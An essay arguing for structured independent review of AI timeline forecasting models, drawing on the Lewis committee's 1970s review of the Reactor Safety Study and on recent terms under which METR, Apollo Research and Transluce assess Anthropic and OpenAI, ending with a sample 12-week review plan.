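| Volunteer critics of the AI 2027 model | Mainly Johnson and titotal | $500 to titotal | One of Lifland's medians moved by 27 months |

The cheapest arrangement in the table had by far the largest effect on a forecast, but $500 is not the full cost of such a review, because titotal had done the work unpaid. A funder who wants the same attention for a less famous model will have to pay for the reviewer's time.

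### The Lewis committee

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated how often American nuclear power stations would have serious accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about sixty people on the study, which took three years and cost around $4 million. They mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the probabilities. The final version, from October 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A widely read summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

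The study was commissioned by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the study when it became the regulator. In July 1977, under pressure from Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the agency, the NRC appointed a review group of seven. Its chair was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and its members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had publicly criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

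Rasmussen's team had stated that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five. In September 1978, Lewis's group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes, such as a fire that disables both a pump and its backup.

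The last of these shows how a modelling choice can be mistaken for a measurement. Suppose two safety devices each fail once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together once in a million demands if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if one failure always brings the other. When Rasmussen's team did not know how closely two failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of these extremes, here about once in 32,000 demands. That is about thirty times the independent rate, and Lewis's group thought the rule arbitrary. A modeller who treats a timeline model's equations as certain hides uncertainty in the same way.

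The group also found the study very hard to follow from one calculation to the next, and thought Rasmussen's team had not dealt properly with some comments on its 1974 draft. It judged that the summary described the report poorly and was open to misuse.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable. It also told its staff to check how they had used the study. But Lewis's group had praised the method and urged the NRC to act on one of the study's more useful results. The study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. That March, a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident's investigators recommended using the method more widely. In 1990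 the NRC completed a new study of five power stations, in which panels of experts estimated the uncertainties and outside scientists reviewed the results.

The Lewis review changed policy because the NRC, which commissioned it, could withdraw its endorsement. Nobody has that power over AI timelines, but a funder or agency that relies on a model could promise before a review to publish the findings and then state how it will use the model. The NRC was also slow, and the summary had been circulating for almost three years when Lewis's group reported.

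### Who pays and who serves

Two recent sets of agreements show what terms a reviewer might obtain today, although they cover AI systems and the companies that build them, not timeline models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

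METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks, but Transluce takes no fee.

A reviewer who refuses a fee can still be under pressure from the company under review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. He adds that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is strong, but it applies less to reviews of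 timeline models, because a modeller who has published the code can't revoke access to it.

Secrecy about payment is a bigger problem for timeline reviews than payment itself. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results for its o3 model. A reviewer can avoid this problem by naming the funder at the start and taking a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Someone other than the funder and the modeller should choose the team.

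Anthropic wants evaluators who have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, although the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A timeline modeller has few secrets to protect, so a right to object publicly to a reviewer, with reasons, should be enough. Lewis's group is a better guide to choosing the team as a whole. It included both a known critic and someone from the industry, so neither side could easily dismiss a finding that both members supported.

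### What reviewers see and what they may publish

Reviewers can sometimes do a useful review from outside the company. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The equivalent for a timeline model would be the code, the input files, dated drafts and written answers from the modeller. The terms should also include at least one conversation with the modeller, since the reason for a headline date may not be in any file, as with *AI 2027*.

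When outsiders have to look inside a company, the small print matters more. The table compares the terms of four recent assessments.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication | What the reviewer may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, under older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Whether redactions or changes were made |
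| METR on AI's contribution to research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by employees need confirmation | The conditions and limits of the work |
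| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, evaluations and records for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions |

The veto in the first row did no visible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic made no redactions. But readers can check this only for published reviews, and they can't tell how many went unpublished. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company gave up its veto over METR's reports under the October terms.

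Much of the evidence stayed private even without the veto. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament then asked the company for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the material could help rival developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

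The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, and outsiders can't check how METR arrived at it. A reviewer should mark the estimate as unverifiable and rerun the forecast with the estimate at each end of its stated range, then once without it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. She was writing about loss of control, but methods for forecasting timelines are also still immature. Until there is agreement on how to audit a forecast, outsiders can't rely on an auditor's approval and need to see the working.

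OpenAI's critics focus on assessors' access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

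The rule on what employees say is worth copying in part. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation requirement protects a company from misquotation but also lets it delay an awkward finding. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

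Reviewers of a timeline model could give the modellers two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft review, then publish it whether or not the modellers agree with it. They would redact only data that belongs to someone else, and would name every conclusion that depends on the redacted data.

### Replies and new versions

METR's (2026) review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report shows how to handle replies. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. It recommended the original to readers and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first claimed and how the report changed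 in response to criticism.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from elsewhere and found the evidence in the report inadequate. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Timeline reviewers also need to be free to give a split verdict, because a date can be reasonable even if the model doesn't support it.

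Modellers should have to answer every major objection in writing, if only with "we disagree", and announce every change to the model. A new equation should always trigger a partial review. For new inputs, one workable rule is to review again if the median moves by more than a fifth of the time remaining until the previous median date. In May 2025, Lifland's first median moved by 18 months when 28 months remained, well over that limit.

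### Objections to institutional review

One objection is that nobody can tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has resolved, so there is no record of accuracy to judge anyone by. With reactors, even an early accident wouldn't have settled who had judged the risk better. American power stations had run for roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the risk of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of one in that time was about 2%. At five times that rate, it was about 10%, so the accident favors the higher rate by only a factor of five.

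Finding mistakes is a different skill from forecasting, and it can be tested. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending papers with nine planted major errors to more than 600 reviewers for a medical journal. On average the reviewers found fewer than three. The organiser of a timeline review could plant errors in a copy of a model and see who catches them.

Two reviewers working separately can also estimate how much they have both missed. If one finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

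N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, a second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Between them the reviewers have found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers find them independently. In practice both will catch the obvious ones, so more than four probably remain.

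Near-term forecasts are another way to test reviewers. Sarma and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt's exercise on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, in which machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Sarma and colleagues also warn that skill at short-range questions may not carry over to AGI. A reviewer's record on such questions is still better evidence about them than their reputation.

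The objection that a review would take too long is harder to answer. The AI 2027 team replaced its timelines model after eight months, so a review that took 14 months, as the Lewis group's did, would have finished after the model was replaced. Sarma and colleagues concede that the objection holds for the shortest timelines, but reply that building something that proves unnecessary would do far less harm than needing it and not having it.

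A better reply is to shorten reviews and focus them on parts that carry over from one version of a model to the next. The Jones growth equation and METR's time horizons appear in several models, so a finding about either stays useful even if one of those models is abandoned. Reviewers can also publish in stages. If the AI 2027 team's critics had released their reproduction results first, readers would have learned of the bug and the missing equations without waiting for an opinion on the whole model. These changes still don't help someone who has to make a decision next week.

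The small pool of experts is also a weakness. Jurkovic, a co-author of the AI 2027 timelines model, reviewed Anthropic's risk report for METR. Hobbhahn, who criticised Biological Anchors, runs Apollo Research. Sarma and colleagues, in their report calling for independent scrutiny, thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and RAND. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. There is no sign that these ties distorted any of the work, but they make it more likely that everyone will overlook the same thing.

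Excluding all these people would leave few reviewers who know the models. But much of a review needs no knowledge of AI. A statistician can check a simulation, and a growth economist is better qualified than most AI researchers to judge the Jones equation. Golub, who criticized *GATE*, is an economist, not an AI forecaster. A team could reserve half its places for people who have never worked for, or taken money from, the groups that build or fund these models, and publish every member's connections to those groups. A second review by a university or government body would help more than screening the first team further.

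The last objection is that an official review may make a weak model look strong. Journalists can fit "independently reviewed" in a headline but have no room there for the list of faults. The summary of WASH-1400 gained its authority from official sponsorship, and the NRC had to issue a formal statement to withdraw it. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can also affect what they predict by attracting money and talent to AI.

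Reviewers can reduce this risk by giving separate verdicts on the code, the inputs, the equations and the stated uncertainty, instead of passing or failing the whole model. They can also state on the first page that they do not endorse the forecast date, and ask the modellers to quote that statement wherever they mention the review. Some readers will ignore it, but readers already treat unreviewed models as authoritative, judging by how widely the AI 2027 forecast circulated before anyone outside the team had checked its code.

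### A sample review cycle

The following hypothetical plan covers a review of one published model of moderate size, which takes 12 weeks and 26 person-weeks of reviewers' time. For comparison, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks.

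| Weeks | Task | Staff and person-weeks | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree terms, fix the version and the target event, write down what would count against the model | Lead reviewer and coordinator: 2 | Published terms, conflicts of interest and thresholds |
| 2–3 | Run the code; rebuild the model separately from the text | Two programmers: 4 | Reproduction report and list of mismatches |
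| 4–5 | Trace influential inputs to their data and re-estimate them | Lead reviewer and AI trends specialist: 4 | Table of inputs with sources, ranges and new dates |
| 6–7 | Measure sensitivity; replace at least one major equation | Statistician, economist and programmer: 6 | Ranking of inputs and equations, with code |
| 8 | Argue for an earlier and a later date | Two outside critics who disagree, and the lead reviewer: 3 | Two failure scenarios, each with a dated sign to watch for |
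| 9 | Write the draft and send it to the modellers | Lead reviewer and statistician: 2 | Draft with numbered objections |
| 10–11 | Check the modellers' corrections and replies | Lead reviewer and programmer: 3 | Record of answers and changes to the date |
| 12 | Publish | Lead reviewer and coordinator: 2 | Original draft, final review, replies and code |

At an assumed $5,000 per person-week, the reviewers would cost $130,000, slightly more than the prizes in the 2022 contest. The modellers would need perhaps two or three weeks, which the funder should also pay for, since a small team may otherwise be unable to reply.

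The team would publish the reproduction report at the end of week 3, so that any serious bug is public before the rest of the work is finished. After publication, the coordinator would spend a day each quarter checking for new versions of the model and for signs of each scenario. If the inputs change enough to trigger a review but the equations stay the same, the team repeats weeks 4 to 7. If an equation changes, it also repeats weeks 2 and 3. A different lead reviewer should take over after two cycles, before the first one becomes too attached to the earlier findings.
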